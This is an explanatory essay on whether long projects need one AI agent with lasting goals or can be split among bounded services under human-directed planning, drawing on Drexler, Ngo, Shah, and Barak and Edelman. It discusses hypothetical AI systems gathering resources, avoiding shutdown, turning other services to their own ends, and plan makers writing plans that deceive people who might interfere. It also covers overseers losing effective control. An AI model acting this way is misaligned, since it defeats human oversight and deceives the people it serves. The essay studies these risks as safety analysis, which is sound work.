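# Long-horizon projects: can bounded AI services do the work of a unified agent?

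## What the dispute is about

A long-horizon project takes months or years, its later steps depend on earlier results, and its plan must change along the way. Examples are developing a drug, running a company and building a spacecraft. AI systems already do parts of this work, but researchers disagree about what it would take for them to do all of it. Some expect that only a single system that keeps its goals from start to finish could do it all. Others think the work divides into limited tasks, which many systems can do under plans that people make and revise.

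Eric Drexler, an engineer known earlier for his work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for dividing the work among bounded services. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described a future of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which general capability comes from many separate services, including the service of building new ones. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler for some months, replied in *Comments on CAIS* (January 2019) that he doubted a collection of limited services could keep up with a unified system.

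The answer matters for safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems whose goals reach far into the future. Staying switched on and gathering resources would help such a system achieve almost any goal, but would only waste computing time for a system that translates one sentence and stops. Ngo rejects many of Drexler's conclusions but agrees that a superintelligence made of services is significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent that maximises without limit. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the safer arrangement can do the work at all, and do it well enough that people will choose it.

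### Three kinds of long project

Drexler uses biomedical research as one example. The search for a cancer treatment involves laboratory technique, experiments, models of biological systems, funding decisions, clinical practice and regulatory oversight. These activities depend on one another over years. A trial in the fourth year may show that the team chose the wrong protein to target in the first, in which case the compounds and animal studies based on that choice lose most of their value.

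Running an organisation has a different difficulty, which the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman describe in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. The leader of a company or country sets a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out, whereas a software developer, an architect or an artist delivers a product that others can judge on its own merits. A firm that sells at a loss to win market share may wait years to learn whether the share was worth the money, and by then competitors, prices and staff will have changed too.

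A long engineering project falls on both sides of that contrast. Engineers can test a valve or a software module the day they finish it. But they may not learn whether they built the right set of parts until they put them together, and an early decision about weight or data format limits everyone's later choices.

Late feedback also makes it harder to train an AI system for such work. Barak and Edelman observe that training on large amounts of data is better suited to goals that can be graded soon. A training process that had to wait three years for each grade would produce very few grades.

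Some project knowledge is also hard to write down. An engineer who has been on the job from the start may know which sensor reads high in cold weather, or why the team dropped the obvious design, without having recorded either. A newcomer with all the documents can still repeat an old mistake. The two sides disagree about how much of this knowledge good notes can capture.

### Services, episodes and agents

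*AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the service's job ends once it has translated the sentence it was given. The limits apply to the job and not to what the system knows, since a good translator of chemistry papers needs to know a lot of chemistry. A service may also be an agent while it works, in the sense that it chooses its own steps towards the result. Drexler counts agents as one class of service, so the dispute is about goals that outlast the task.

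An episode is one bounded run of a system. When the run ends, the system keeps only what was written down outside it. For example, a coding model might open a company's software, fix one bug, write a note about the change and shut down. The next episode starts from the repaired software and the note. The project record is all the plans, notes, code, tests and logs that episodes leave behind. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, starts its episodes and maintains the record.

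A unified agent is one system that holds a goal throughout a project, plans towards it and directs its own actions. For example, someone might tell a system in January to make an online shop profitable by December. The system then sets prices, picks suppliers and, in June, replaces its own plan with a better one, and nobody else makes any decisions between January and December.

An orchestrator assigns tasks to other systems and combines their results. For example, an orchestrator might split a review of 2,000 papers among twenty reading systems and merge their summaries. It could finish in an hour, so calling a system an orchestrator doesn't imply that it has lasting goals. Drexler considers coordinating other services a service too. He later wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

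In human-directed planning, AI may propose plans, but people choose among them, set the limits and decide on revisions. A head of research might ask an AI for five possible programmes for the coming year, each with its costs and risks, then pick one, cap the budget and schedule a review for June.

The power to choose means little if a person cannot judge the options. Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two imaginary systems. Their "AI Advisor" simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something a person can follow, such as revenue. Leaders then decide and look at the results. Their "AI CEO" picks a long-term strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the company sticks with it, much as a chess program may give up its queen for reasons spread over an enormous tree of moves. The company's board could still have every legal power to refuse, but in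 practice it would have to trust the system blindly.

### What has to last

In everyday speech, an agent has a goal, some picture of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. These four are often divided among people and machines, though it is easy to assume that an AI system must have them all in one place because a person does. When a driver uses a navigation device, for example, the driver chooses the destination and steers, while the device works out the route from traffic data that other machines collect. Together they get the car to the airport, though none of them does everything the trip requires.

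Agency can be divided in the same way over time. A long project needs four things to last from one month to the next: the aim, the plan, the knowledge of where things stand, and the authority to change course. Each can be held in a model's working context (the text it can process at one time), in the project record, or by people. The table uses the invented example of a bank that spends two years moving its payments to new software.

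| What must last | In the working context | In the project record | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | The instruction to move all payments without an outage | A statement of purpose that every new episode loads | A head of payments who knows why the bank wants the move |
| The plan | Next steps that the model produced earlier in the run | A schedule of tasks and their dependencies | Team leads who meet each week to set the order of work |
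| Where things stand | The last hour of test output | Code, test results and a log of failed attempts | An engineer who remembers why the first attempt failed |
| Authority to change course | A standing permission for the model to rewrite the plan | A rule that work stops if errors pass a set limit | A committee that alone may drop a feature |

The places are not equally good for every purpose. A working context is finite and disappears when the episode ends, so keeping anything there for two years requires either a two-year episode or constant copying into the record. People forget things and leave. Documents are poorly suited to holding authority, because a file can contain the rule that work must stop, but the harness or a person has to enforce it.

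The table also helps distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: using one model, keeping one record, and having one agent with lasting goals. Suppose the bank calls the same model in a thousand separate episodes, all with the same skills and probably the same habits. If the aim is in a file and a committee rewrites the plan each month, the model has no goal of its own that spans the two years, so the episodes are not yet a unified agent. If someone changes the file on Tuesday night, Wednesday's episodes work towards a different aim.

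Services that each run only short episodes may still behave together like one agent with one goal. For example, one system could pick the next task, another do it, and a third accept or reject the result, with the goal stored in a file and the loop running for a year without anyone reading that file. Drexler acknowledges that combinations of services could implement complex agent behaviour, up to that of a fully unitary system, and warns that coupled services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He sees no sharp line between agents and non-agents. People could regain control of such a loop by editing the file, provided that nothing in the loop prevents them from doing so.

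Training might also leave the same unstated preference in every copy of a model, and that preference would carry over from episode to episode without appearing in any note. A project record that shows no hidden aim is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do when it has the chance to steer the outcome.

### Three positions

Some people think long projects need a unified agent because the steps are too entangled, and the relevant understanding too hard to hand over, for separate services to compete. That agent could still have parts. Ngo accepts that an advanced AI might be modular inside, but doubts that it could stay competitive if people had to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules fit together.

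Drexler argues that bounded services are enough when humans direct the planning. People set the aims and hold the authority, and AI supplies options, forecasts and finished pieces of work. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points to how institutions already organise ambitious undertakings through authority, delegation, accountability and review, without controlling anyone's private thoughts. Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They accept for the sake of argument that an AI able to carry out strategies over years could exist, but they expect it to gain little from its extra intelligence, because large social systems are chaotic and beyond some point even the cleverest forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely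 by AI, and do not expect the all-AI firm to have a decisive advantage.

A third view, between these, is that a long project needs an orchestrator that keeps running, but people can stay in control of the project's aim. The orchestrator would keep track of the plan and the state of the work for months, while a committee would decide the purpose and could stop the work. Ngo describes such a system as a danger in his reply. He argues that an overseer allocating other services on a large scale would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans, and that it could turn those services to its own ends if it were goal-oriented. Someone can accept that the overseer would need long episodes and still doubt that it would have goals of its own.

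Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer itself into bounded services, and says the real disagreement would then be over how competitive the divided version is. Experiments can measure that, but it is harder to find out whether people who formally control a project's aim still control it in practice. Ngo expects pressure for efficiency to push them out, since a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on the AI's advice. Humans could stop directing a project's planning without any change to the software.

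### Four questions for the evidence

Studies of AI agents differ so much in design that a success in one and a failure in another may have no bearing on each other. Four questions make the studies easier to compare.

- How long did the work last? Calendar time, the machine's running time and the time a skilled person would need can differ enormously. An agent that finishes a person's week of programming in an afternoon has done a large task, but it has not had to wait a year for bad news.
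- What carried the aim between episodes? It may have been an unbroken context, a file, or a researcher who typed the goal in again each morning. In the last case some of the credit for continuity belongs to the researcher.
- Who revised the plan? If the first plan happened to work, nobody did, and the study says little about the hardest part of a long project. If people stepped in, it matters whether they chose between real alternatives or approved whatever the system put in front of them.
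- Did anyone try another arrangement on the same work? A unified agent that completes a project shows that a unified agent can do it. To show that the project needed one, researchers would have to give the same job to divided services, with a comparable model, budget and set of tools, and watch them fail. The claim that bounded services are enough is easier to support, since one clear success on a project of the right kind would count for a lot, though it would leave open whether a unified agent could have done the job faster or more cheaply.

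## Drexler's argument that long projects divide into bounded tasks

A project can last ten years even though no single task in it takes that long. A forecast of sea level in 2100, for example, concerns the distant future, but a forecasting service might produce it in an hour and then shut down. Drexler relies on this difference throughout his 2019 report. He holds that high intelligence doesn't by itself give a system open-ended goals, even when people apply it to broad, long-term problems.

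His argument about long projects is spread over several chapters, and put together it runs roughly as follows.

1. People want AI systems for the services they provide, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient.
2. Broad undertakings consist of many different tasks, which need different knowledge and exchange only limited information.
3. Each task has an end point and a budget, or people can give it both. This includes the tasks that hold a project together, such as asking people what they want, choosing systems for a job, supplying resources, monitoring quality and making upgrades.
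4. A system can bring any level of intelligence to such a task without acquiring goals that outlast it.
5. People can make the strategic choices themselves without falling behind competitors who leave those choices to AI.
6. Putting all the work inside one agent would not remove any of it, and would make it harder to inspect.

Drexler concludes that a unified agent with lasting goals offers no compelling advantage over a set of services.

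The first premise is close to a definition, but the other five are at least partly empirical and could be false. Tasks might need so much shared understanding that dividing them takes more work than it saves. For some tasks, nobody may be able to say what counts as finished. Training might give systems preferences that persist whatever job they are doing. Firms that keep people in charge might lose to firms that don't, and a single agent might do the same work more cheaply.

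### Dividing the knowledge and limiting the goals

Most of Drexler's evidence that work can be divided comes from the human division of labour. A chemical company doesn't expect one person to master organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people learn these subjects in parallel, because learning one requires little knowledge of the others. Drexler adds that whoever coordinates the specialists needs only a small part of what each knows. He expects AI systems to follow the same pattern.

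He also cites a 2017 machine translation system with thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to several of them. During training, the experts came to handle different features of grammar and meaning without being assigned specialities. Drexler takes this as a sign that even a task that looks indivisible benefits from specialisation. This only weakly supports his larger claim, because the experts learned together inside one system, and Ngo already accepts that a unified agent could have modules. The result does not show whether separately built services could work together as well over several years.

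Decomposition means dividing a project into tasks that people or systems can specify, do and check separately. How well it works depends on the project. A drug company's accountants can probably work without knowing the details of its chemistry, but its toxicologists need them, because a chemist who changes one part of a molecule to make it more potent may invalidate a year of their work.

Drexler's argument about goals starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People often cite the thesis as a warning that a very capable system might have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that it also applies to harmless goals, so people could give even the most capable system imaginable a short task with a fixed end.

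A goal can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky telling him around 1990 that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could still have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. Bounding the goal would also require limits on the machine's time and equipment. Drexler thinks practical tasks come with such limits because customers want results without undue cost or delay. He also expects developers who select systems for efficiency to reject any that use computing time on other things. This last expectation is a prediction about training, and a lasting preference might survive the selection if it used almost no computing time or happened to help on most tasks.

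### How a planning job divides

Planning looks like the hardest kind of work to bound. A good planner has to model the world, compare possible futures and discuss its proposals with people, and Drexler acknowledges that these abilities match the classic picture of a dangerous AI. He responds by asking what a planning job consists of, taking engineering design as his case. Suppose a town wants a footbridge over its river. His architecture would handle the job like this:

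1. A conversational system takes in the council's wishes and sketches and produces an informal description. The bridge should be wide enough for bicycles and low enough to keep the view of the weir.
2. A second system turns the description into a technical specification, with a span, a load and a budget. It goes back to the council when two wishes conflict.
3. A design system generates candidate bridges, simulates each one and scores it against the specification. The scoring also covers requirements that nobody thought to mention, such as not swaying when a crowd walks across.
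4. The system stores the reusable parts of new designs in a shared library, with an index, so that later jobs can build on them.
5. Other systems screen the finished designs and compare them with competing proposals.
6. The council picks a design and a contractor builds it.
7. Reports on how the bridge performs go back to the design systems and inform later bridges.

A separate development process builds and upgrades the design systems, so none of them has the task of improving itself. The memory carried from one bridge to the next is stored in the library and the performance reports, which are part of what the previous section called the project record.

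Drexler notes that human engineers already organise design in the same general way. He argues that his version is no more complicated than a single agent that has learned engineering, because that agent would also have to interpret the request, generate candidates and test them. He expects finer divisions in practice, because designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft's structure.

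The architecture depends heavily on the third step. Simulation can rule out a bad bridge design before construction, but it is a much less reliable guide to what a drug will do in patients or how rivals will respond to a company's strategy. Tasks in those fields can still be bounded, but more of the testing has to happen after deployment, and each round can take months or years.

Drexler treats consulting people as part of the design job, since the purpose of a design is to give them what they want. He thinks some problems would remain, since people can approve things that harm them, and developers competing for customers may produce advisers whose advice is appealing but bad. He therefore distinguishes two ways to optimise advice. Optimising an adviser for the results it brings about rewards it for manipulating people into accepting its plans. An adviser could instead be optimised to propose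 plans that would work well if people chose them, without trying to influence that choice.

### A ten-year drug programme

In his chapter on biomedical research, Drexler responds to an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system has the task of curing cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler finds it hard to see why developers would treat even cancer research as one task for one system. He expects AI to take over the field's many technical and managerial tasks piece by piece.

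The table applies Drexler's division of roles to an invented programme. A checker is the test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a piece of work.

| Years | Task for AI services | End point | Checker | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rank the proteins that a drug might act on | A list of twenty, with the evidence for each | Critic models, then laboratory tests of the top five | A research committee picks one target |
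| 2–3 | Design compounds and plan their laboratory tests | Three compounds within set limits for strength and toxicity, or an exhausted budget | A separate laboratory that repeats the tests | Managers choose one compound to fund |
| 4 | Plan and analyse animal studies | A finished safety report | Toxicologists outside the project | A regulator allows or refuses human trials |
| 5–6 | Draft the plan for small trials and analyse the data | The last patient's final visit | An independent safety board | Patients consent, and the firm decides whether to run a large trial |
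| 7–9 | Schedule the large trial and analyse its results | The analysis that the trial plan calls for | Outside statisticians | The firm continues or stops at fixed review dates |
| 10 | Assemble the application for approval | A complete file | The regulator's reviewers | The regulator approves or refuses the drug |

No service in the table has to run for ten years. The large trial lasts three years, but a service could check its data in a short episode each night. The committee and the firm hold the long-term aim.

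Humans would have to make many of these decisions anyway, because, as Drexler observes, law, regulation and institutional rules often require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical use. He suggests that AI could improve this oversight, for example by describing a complicated research proposal in terms of its likely consequences for people, or by picking out the few points in a long plan that people would most want to examine.

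A late failure is a harder test of the arrangement. Suppose the first patients show no benefit in year six, most likely because the committee chose the wrong protein in year one. Every checker may have done its job properly, because none had the task of assessing whether the whole programme still made sense. The firm would have to make that a task too, perhaps through a yearly review in which services reread the full project record and set out the cost of stopping, changing the target or trying different patients.

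A yearly review easily counts as one of Drexler's bounded coordinating tasks. Whether it would catch the mistake depends on what people wrote down. If the chemists had doubts about the protein in year one but left them out of their report, a system that starts each review from the documents won't find them.

### Why strategy can wait

The human decisions in the programme take weeks or months, so Drexler needs to explain why a faster competitor wouldn't win by leaving them to AI. To do this, he distinguishes tactics from strategy. Tactical choices include steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile and trading shares within a fraction of a second. Computers react much faster than people, so anyone who makes these choices without them may lose. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to delegate such choices.

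Strategic choices guide action over a long period, so a better choice is usually worth more than a quicker one. A strategy that people develop slowly can still include fast responses. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which officials have planned and revised over decades, and which provides for a massive counterstrike at very short notice. The drug firm could likewise decide in advance that a monitoring service must halt dosing as soon as a certain side effect appears, so that nobody would need to deliberate during the emergency.

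Drexler also argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options. It wouldn't need an exact model of how its users weigh cost against risk. It could discard any plan that is worse than another on at least one count and better on none, then show people the remaining plans with their costs, benefits and risks. In a 2018 talk, Drexler deliberately chose a difficult example, the use of military power. A commander could ask for plans that strike different balances between the effect on enemy forces, the danger to civilians and the reaction abroad.

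Drexler points out that people normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances and preferences change, so adopting one need not involve a long-term commitment. The drug firm can adopt a ten-year strategy in January and commit money only up to the next review. Until then, its staff use the strategy to decide which work to do first. If a rival publishes better results in the autumn, the firm can write a new strategy.

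Some choices, however, are hard to reverse. Once the firm has built a factory for one compound, changing course means losing most of what the factory cost. Barak and Edelman's imagined AI chief executive is a harder case for Drexler, because its strategy works only if the company sticks with it. The board could ruin such a strategy by repeatedly reconsidering it, but if it never reconsidered, it would give up the control Drexler wants it to keep.

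Drexler expects that events will rarely demand a rapid and unforeseen change of strategy. If one did, a leader could scan a short list of good options and pick one by instinct. He also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because handing increasingly high-level decisions to AI brings growing risks and shrinking benefits. That prediction assumes that people lack high confidence that AI will choose as they would wish. If AI advice proved right year after year, their confidence would grow, and Ngo's doubt about whether senior decision-makers would stay in charge would become more pressing.

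### After language models

Drexler wrote the report before large language models became central to the field. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Four years after the report, he acknowledged that this significantly weakened one of his arguments against unified agents, that packing so many abilities into one system would be needlessly complex. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected. But he saw no conflict between broad ability and bounded work, because a general model can take on a narrow job after some extra training or with just a suitable prompt.

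By then Drexler had published an essay on what he calls the open agency model, which depends on separating roles. Under this arrangement, people supply the goals as prompts, several generative models propose plans, and other models criticise the plans and help people choose. Various agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors report problems that may call for a revision. In principle the same large model could fill every role, but it matters to Drexler that a system that proposes a plan doesn't also approve it, carry it out and audit the result.

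This version deals with long projects more directly than the 2019 report. Drexler accepts that a unified agent may be efficient and harmless for a narrow job with quick decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game. He thinks open agencies best suit work that needs many skills coordinated over time, such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug. He argues that merging all the roles into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and that any gain in simplicity would be illusory. The essay offers no measurements to support this. A unified agent would at least avoid the work of explaining each plan to the next system, which would be substantial on a ten-year project.

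Written plans are central to the design because other systems must be able to read a plan to act on it. Drexler says that people may be able to read it too, with caveats, and that they can reject a plan whose explanation is poor. In a long project, a written plan also remains available after the system that wrote it shuts down, so a new model could take over in year five and start from the same document.

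*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of two years of essays, relates the model to how human institutions work. Planning teams produce alternatives, leaders choose among them, operating units carry out limited tasks, and monitoring leads to changes in the plan. Drexler's example is the Moon landing, which succeeded although nobody involved understood all of it. He also argues that the worry that an AI might resist changes to its goals doesn't arise when "plans include plans for revising plans". In the drug programme, the yearly review would be scheduled from the start, so changing the target in year six would be part of the plan and wouldn't threaten any system's purpose.

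The Moon landing shows that people can complete an enormous project by dividing the work. But those people had lasting goals and remembered last year's meetings, so the landing doesn't show how much continuity an institution would keep if its workers started each day without those goals or memories.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also observes that systems made of several components have become dominant and that orchestration has become central to how people use AI. Drexler interprets the spread of "agentic" products as a way of organising work on particular tasks. If he is right about the trend, developers find divided systems useful today, but the trend is much weaker evidence that such systems can keep a project going for several years and through a failed plan.

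*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to these essays, says that Drexler wants people to see what they could build, and that the essays are neither straight prediction nor quite prescription. The guide also lists questions he says little about, including when people would still want agents if they had plenty of powerful non-agent systems. The 2019 report does make predictions on this point, claiming that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategy. Someone could therefore accept that bounded services can run a long project and still doubt that companies will use them that way.

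### What Drexler concedes

Drexler accepts that a world of services could still contain dangerous agents. He draws no sharp line between services and agents, and he treats the unified agent as a possible branch off the path to comprehensive services. Services that can build any AI system could also build a unified agent. He expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He hopes that by then people would have highly capable services to help them control it.

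Drexler calls for two kinds of research to guard against coupled services developing agent-like behaviour. One would study how to design stable, reliable and transparent systems. The other would study agents, which would help designers recognise risky behaviour when it starts to appear. A long project gives such behaviour more time to develop. A yearly review, a nightly data check and an automatic budget rule might each be harmless, but together they could keep a drug programme going long after its managers had stopped paying attention.

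Some of the pressure towards lasting goals acts on the system as a whole. Drexler calls tendencies that arise without a planner "tropisms", borrowing the biological term for a plant's growth towards light. For example, useful software tends to stay in operation because people keep paying for it, and successful services attract more computing power, but no individual service has to have either outcome as a goal. Drexler thinks it would be a mistake to infer from such tendencies that the system has a will, just as it would be for an economy.

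Drexler writes that it would be natural for the organisations that use the services to pursue self-preservation, resources and greater capability, even though these aims would only hinder the bounded services themselves. The drug firm might divide its programme perfectly and still spend all ten years trying to weaken its regulator, with each step of that effort set up as a separate, well-defined task. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said he worried less about whether organisations would build aligned AI than about whether the organisations themselves were aligned with general goals.

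## Arguments that long projects need one system with lasting goals

Drexler's model requires each service to be limited enough to be safe, and the services together to work well enough that people don't choose something else. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argues that it is hard to meet both requirements, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weaker ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

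Ngo gives several reasons why long projects would need one system with lasting goals, and other AI safety researchers have added theirs. Some of these arguments are about how much a single system has to understand, and others are about who makes the decisions. Either kind can succeed without showing that any system needs a lasting goal.

### Understanding that changes during the work

Ngo uses his own essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind for most of the writing. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how several services could share the job of understanding an idea like that, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote essays.

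Suppose the writer discovers halfway through that an objection rests on a misreading. A paragraph that seemed finished is now wrong, and the introduction describes an argument that no longer exists. A service given a summary and told to write the fourth paragraph would probably not notice. Similarly, in a drug programme, a strange result in an animal study may change what the chemists think their compound does, and therefore which old results they should reread. Nobody could have listed those results in advance.

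One reply is that a single service could hold the understanding needed for the whole essay, write it, and shut down after delivering the text. Drexler limits a service's task but not its knowledge, so this system would still be a service. The example therefore shows that some tasks need one system from start to finish. To extend it to a ten-year project, Ngo would also have to show that the understanding cannot be passed from one system to another.

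Ngo's essay summarizing Drexler's ideas also offers some evidence on hand-offs. Drexler talked with Ngo over several months and commented on early drafts, which Ngo then changed. Ngo still warns readers that he has probably misrepresented Drexler in places. Even though they could question each other directly, Drexler got most of a complicated idea across to Ngo but perhaps not all of it. A new episode that reads old notes can't question the episode that wrote them, though it may read far more of them than a person would.

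The example reflects Ngo's broader doubt that an AI could compete if people had to understand how its modules fit together. Developers in 2019 already got better results on fairly simple tasks by training a system end to end, adjusting all its parts together to improve the final result. Ngo thinks this is because people aren't clever enough to understand the best ways of organising thought. He adds that Drexler can't drop the requirement that each service has a known task, since otherwise each lobe of a human brain would count as a service.

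This argument gives some reason not to keep the project record readable. Models might pass more information to each other in long strings of numbers than in English. A drug company would probably accept losing a few days a year to keep its notes readable, because its managers and regulators need to read them. But if keeping them readable lost half of what its systems had learned, a rival with unreadable notes could pull ahead. In either case, the rival's system would understand the project better, but it wouldn't need any goal beyond its current task.

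### An orchestrator with long episodes

Even if the tasks can be divided, something has to assign them and combine the results. Ngo accepts that developers can train many services to be naturally bounded, but he is much less sure that this works for the orchestrator, which he expects to need very long episodes. Combining services to do new kinds of work would also take superhuman planning ability and a broad understanding of the world. An orchestrator with its own goals could use the services to pursue them, because the approach assumes that some combination of services can do most complex tasks.

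Breadth alone doesn't make an orchestrator dangerous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed summary of Drexler's report, pointed out in reply to Ngo that a translation service also needs broad knowledge. The length of the episodes is the harder issue. Shah suggested splitting any long task between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a plan executor, which takes an unfinished plan and carries out its next step. With a monitor added, a two-year move of a bank's payments to new software might work like this:

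1. The plan maker reads the project record, chooses the next system to move, and writes down what would count as a sign of trouble.
2. The executor moves that system, records what happened and shuts down.
3. The monitor compares the outcome with the signs of trouble. If customers' payments are arriving late, it stops the work and asks for a new plan.
4. A new episode of the plan maker reads the old plan, the reasons for it and the monitor's report, then writes a revision.

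No episode lasts longer than a day, but the loop can run for two years. A plan maker asked to cure cancer could spend its hour writing a plan that extends far beyond that hour and includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. The executor would then carry it out step by step. Shah at first overlooked this possibility and thought that a combination of this kind would have no reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off.

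Shah conceded the point. He still felt that the danger was easier to deal with in a written plan than in the service, though he couldn't fully explain why. One reason might be that people can read and reject a plan before anything happens, but this protects them only if they read it. A developer who wanted the fastest system could remove the review and have the plan maker write for the executor alone.

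So it seems possible to build an orchestrator from bounded services. Ngo's question of how competitive the divided version would be is still open, and Shah agreed that the answer depends entirely on how well the work divides.

The drawback of dividing an orchestrator is mostly that each new planning episode has to reconstruct the state of the project from the record. This is a minor delay if it takes ten minutes and the bank revises its plan once a week. But if the record omits a warning that came up in an earlier episode, the bank could spend six months on a system it should have left alone.

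A continuous orchestrator would still have some of this problem, because its working context is finite. Over two years, it too would have to summarise old events and rely on its own notes. In practice, one very long episode might resemble a series of short ones with better notes between them. Ngo's argument still shows that a long project needs some continuing supervision. Whether one system has to provide it depends on how much information is lost in the notes between episodes.

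### The chief executive with nothing to add

Even if AI starts out as a set of services, Ngo expects companies to drop chief executives who add nothing to its advice. He thinks the narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and takes actions, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats people discuss.

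They disagree about how strongly competition pushes in this direction. Drexler calls the arguments for handing strategic control to AI "surprisingly weak". He expects people to delegate fast tactical responses but to keep choosing among good strategies at their own pace. He adds that defenders who prepare in time could give their security systems an enormous advantage in resources for analysis, planning and intelligence. A country or company with that advantage could take longer over its strategic decisions.

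Shah agreed with Drexler on this question. He expected people to stay in charge of nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped with problems such as curing cancer and ending global poverty. He compared this to a driver who follows almost every instruction from a map application but checks that the route doesn't lead down a closed road. Checking needn't slow the driver much, because the application does most of the route planning.

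Ngo replied that a person in this position isn't meaningfully in the loop, because the AI runs the company while the person stands ready to stop it. He said the AI had become the chief executive and the people had become the board of directors. Shah answered that people do have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with what they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

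Both descriptions could be accurate. A board can dismiss a chief executive whose strategy it doesn't fully understand, but this will be harder after ten years of good results, when nobody else knows how the company works. Ngo's argument also leaves out some reasons to keep a person. A regulator may want a named individual to answer for a drug trial, and shareholders may want someone they can sue. These reasons hold even if the AI has better ideas than the person, and they will probably matter more in a hospital than in an online shop.

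A company that removed all its managers wouldn't necessarily end up with a unified agent, since separate services could keep working towards a written goal that no person checks. Ngo can predict that the services will merge only by relying on his earlier claim that integrated systems work better than divided ones. Without that claim, his argument shows only that people may stop choosing a project's direction, which would undermine human-directed planning whether or not the services remain bounded.

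### Do integrated systems win in the end?

Shah disagreed with Drexler about integration. He expected services to arrive first, since structured systems need less computing power, but he thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. He based this on the recent history of deep learning, in which systems trained end to end had overtaken structured ones in computer vision and language and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. He thought an opaque, well-integrated system would beat a transparent collection of services at any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size.

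He limited this claim to tasks like those in the system's training, and expected a structured system to cope better with unfamiliar circumstances. That exception is significant for long projects. A company starting a drug programme, for example, doesn't know which rivals or side effects will appear years later.

Two years later Shah restated his view, writing that integrated systems overtake structured ones later on harder tasks. Developers would therefore use structured systems for the most complex tasks of the day, then replace them with integrated systems as resources grew, while structured systems took on still harder tasks. If he is right, ten-year projects should be among the last to switch to integrated systems, because they are difficult and few completed examples exist to train on. They could switch sooner if skills learned on shorter projects transferred well.

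In correspondence that Shah published with permission, Drexler replied that unified agents look simpler and more efficient only because people imagine them as closed boxes and ignore the machinery inside. He argued that whatever integrates different skills inside an agent could also integrate separate services. For example, developers could train frequently combined services together or let them exchange learned strings of numbers. He also thought that most skills, such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek, need few direct connections to each other, and he attributed this to the tasks themselves rather than to human limitations.

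Shah replied that as developers integrated services more closely, people would find it harder to work out what information each service had or to notice when one was behaving badly. Drexler's services might then match a unified system's performance, but only by losing some of the transparency that made them attractive. Ngo describes much the same trade-off, and nobody in the exchange had measurements of its size.

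Shah treated opacity and lasting goals as separate. He thought it reasonable to predict that even well-integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and wouldn't search broadly for long-term plans. He still worried that training might produce goals nobody intended. Ngo expects that unified agents pursuing unlimited goals will eventually overtake systems of services, because they will have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves. He doesn't trust governments and companies to coordinate well enough to stop people building such agents.

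Ngo predicted that if many services needed similar abilities, it would be more efficient to put those abilities in one system that could pick up new tasks quickly. General-purpose language models have since settled this part of the argument, because their training costs favour a single shared system. One company can train a large model at enormous expense, and a hospital can then adapt it for comparatively little to write letters, arrange shifts and answer patients' questions. Drexler's report could give the impression that developers would train a separate system for each of these jobs.

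Automation could then spread more suddenly than in Drexler's model, because most of the cost comes before the first task and adding further tasks costs little. A few companies would supply the models behind most services. Developers would still have a reason to specialise, since a smaller model costs less to run, but that reason is weaker for jobs that benefit more from general ability. A translator may not need much of it, whereas a system that does a chief executive's job may benefit from as much as it can get. The orchestrator of a long project is probably closer to the chief executive.

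General models also make it harder to keep the services independent. If the planner, the executor and the checker come from the same base model, they may share a flaw, and the checker may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. This weakens one of the main safety advantages of dividing the work. Sharing a model doesn't make the services one agent, though, since the hospital's letter writer and its shift planner can use the same model without sharing a goal or any record of each other's work.

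### Does succeeding at a long task mean wanting something?

In 2023, language models were bad at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and didn't seem to want anything. Nate Soares argued that year that these were more or less the same fact, and that it would be extremely surprising if an AI got good at long tasks without acting more as though it wanted things. His argument would apply even to a perfectly divided project.

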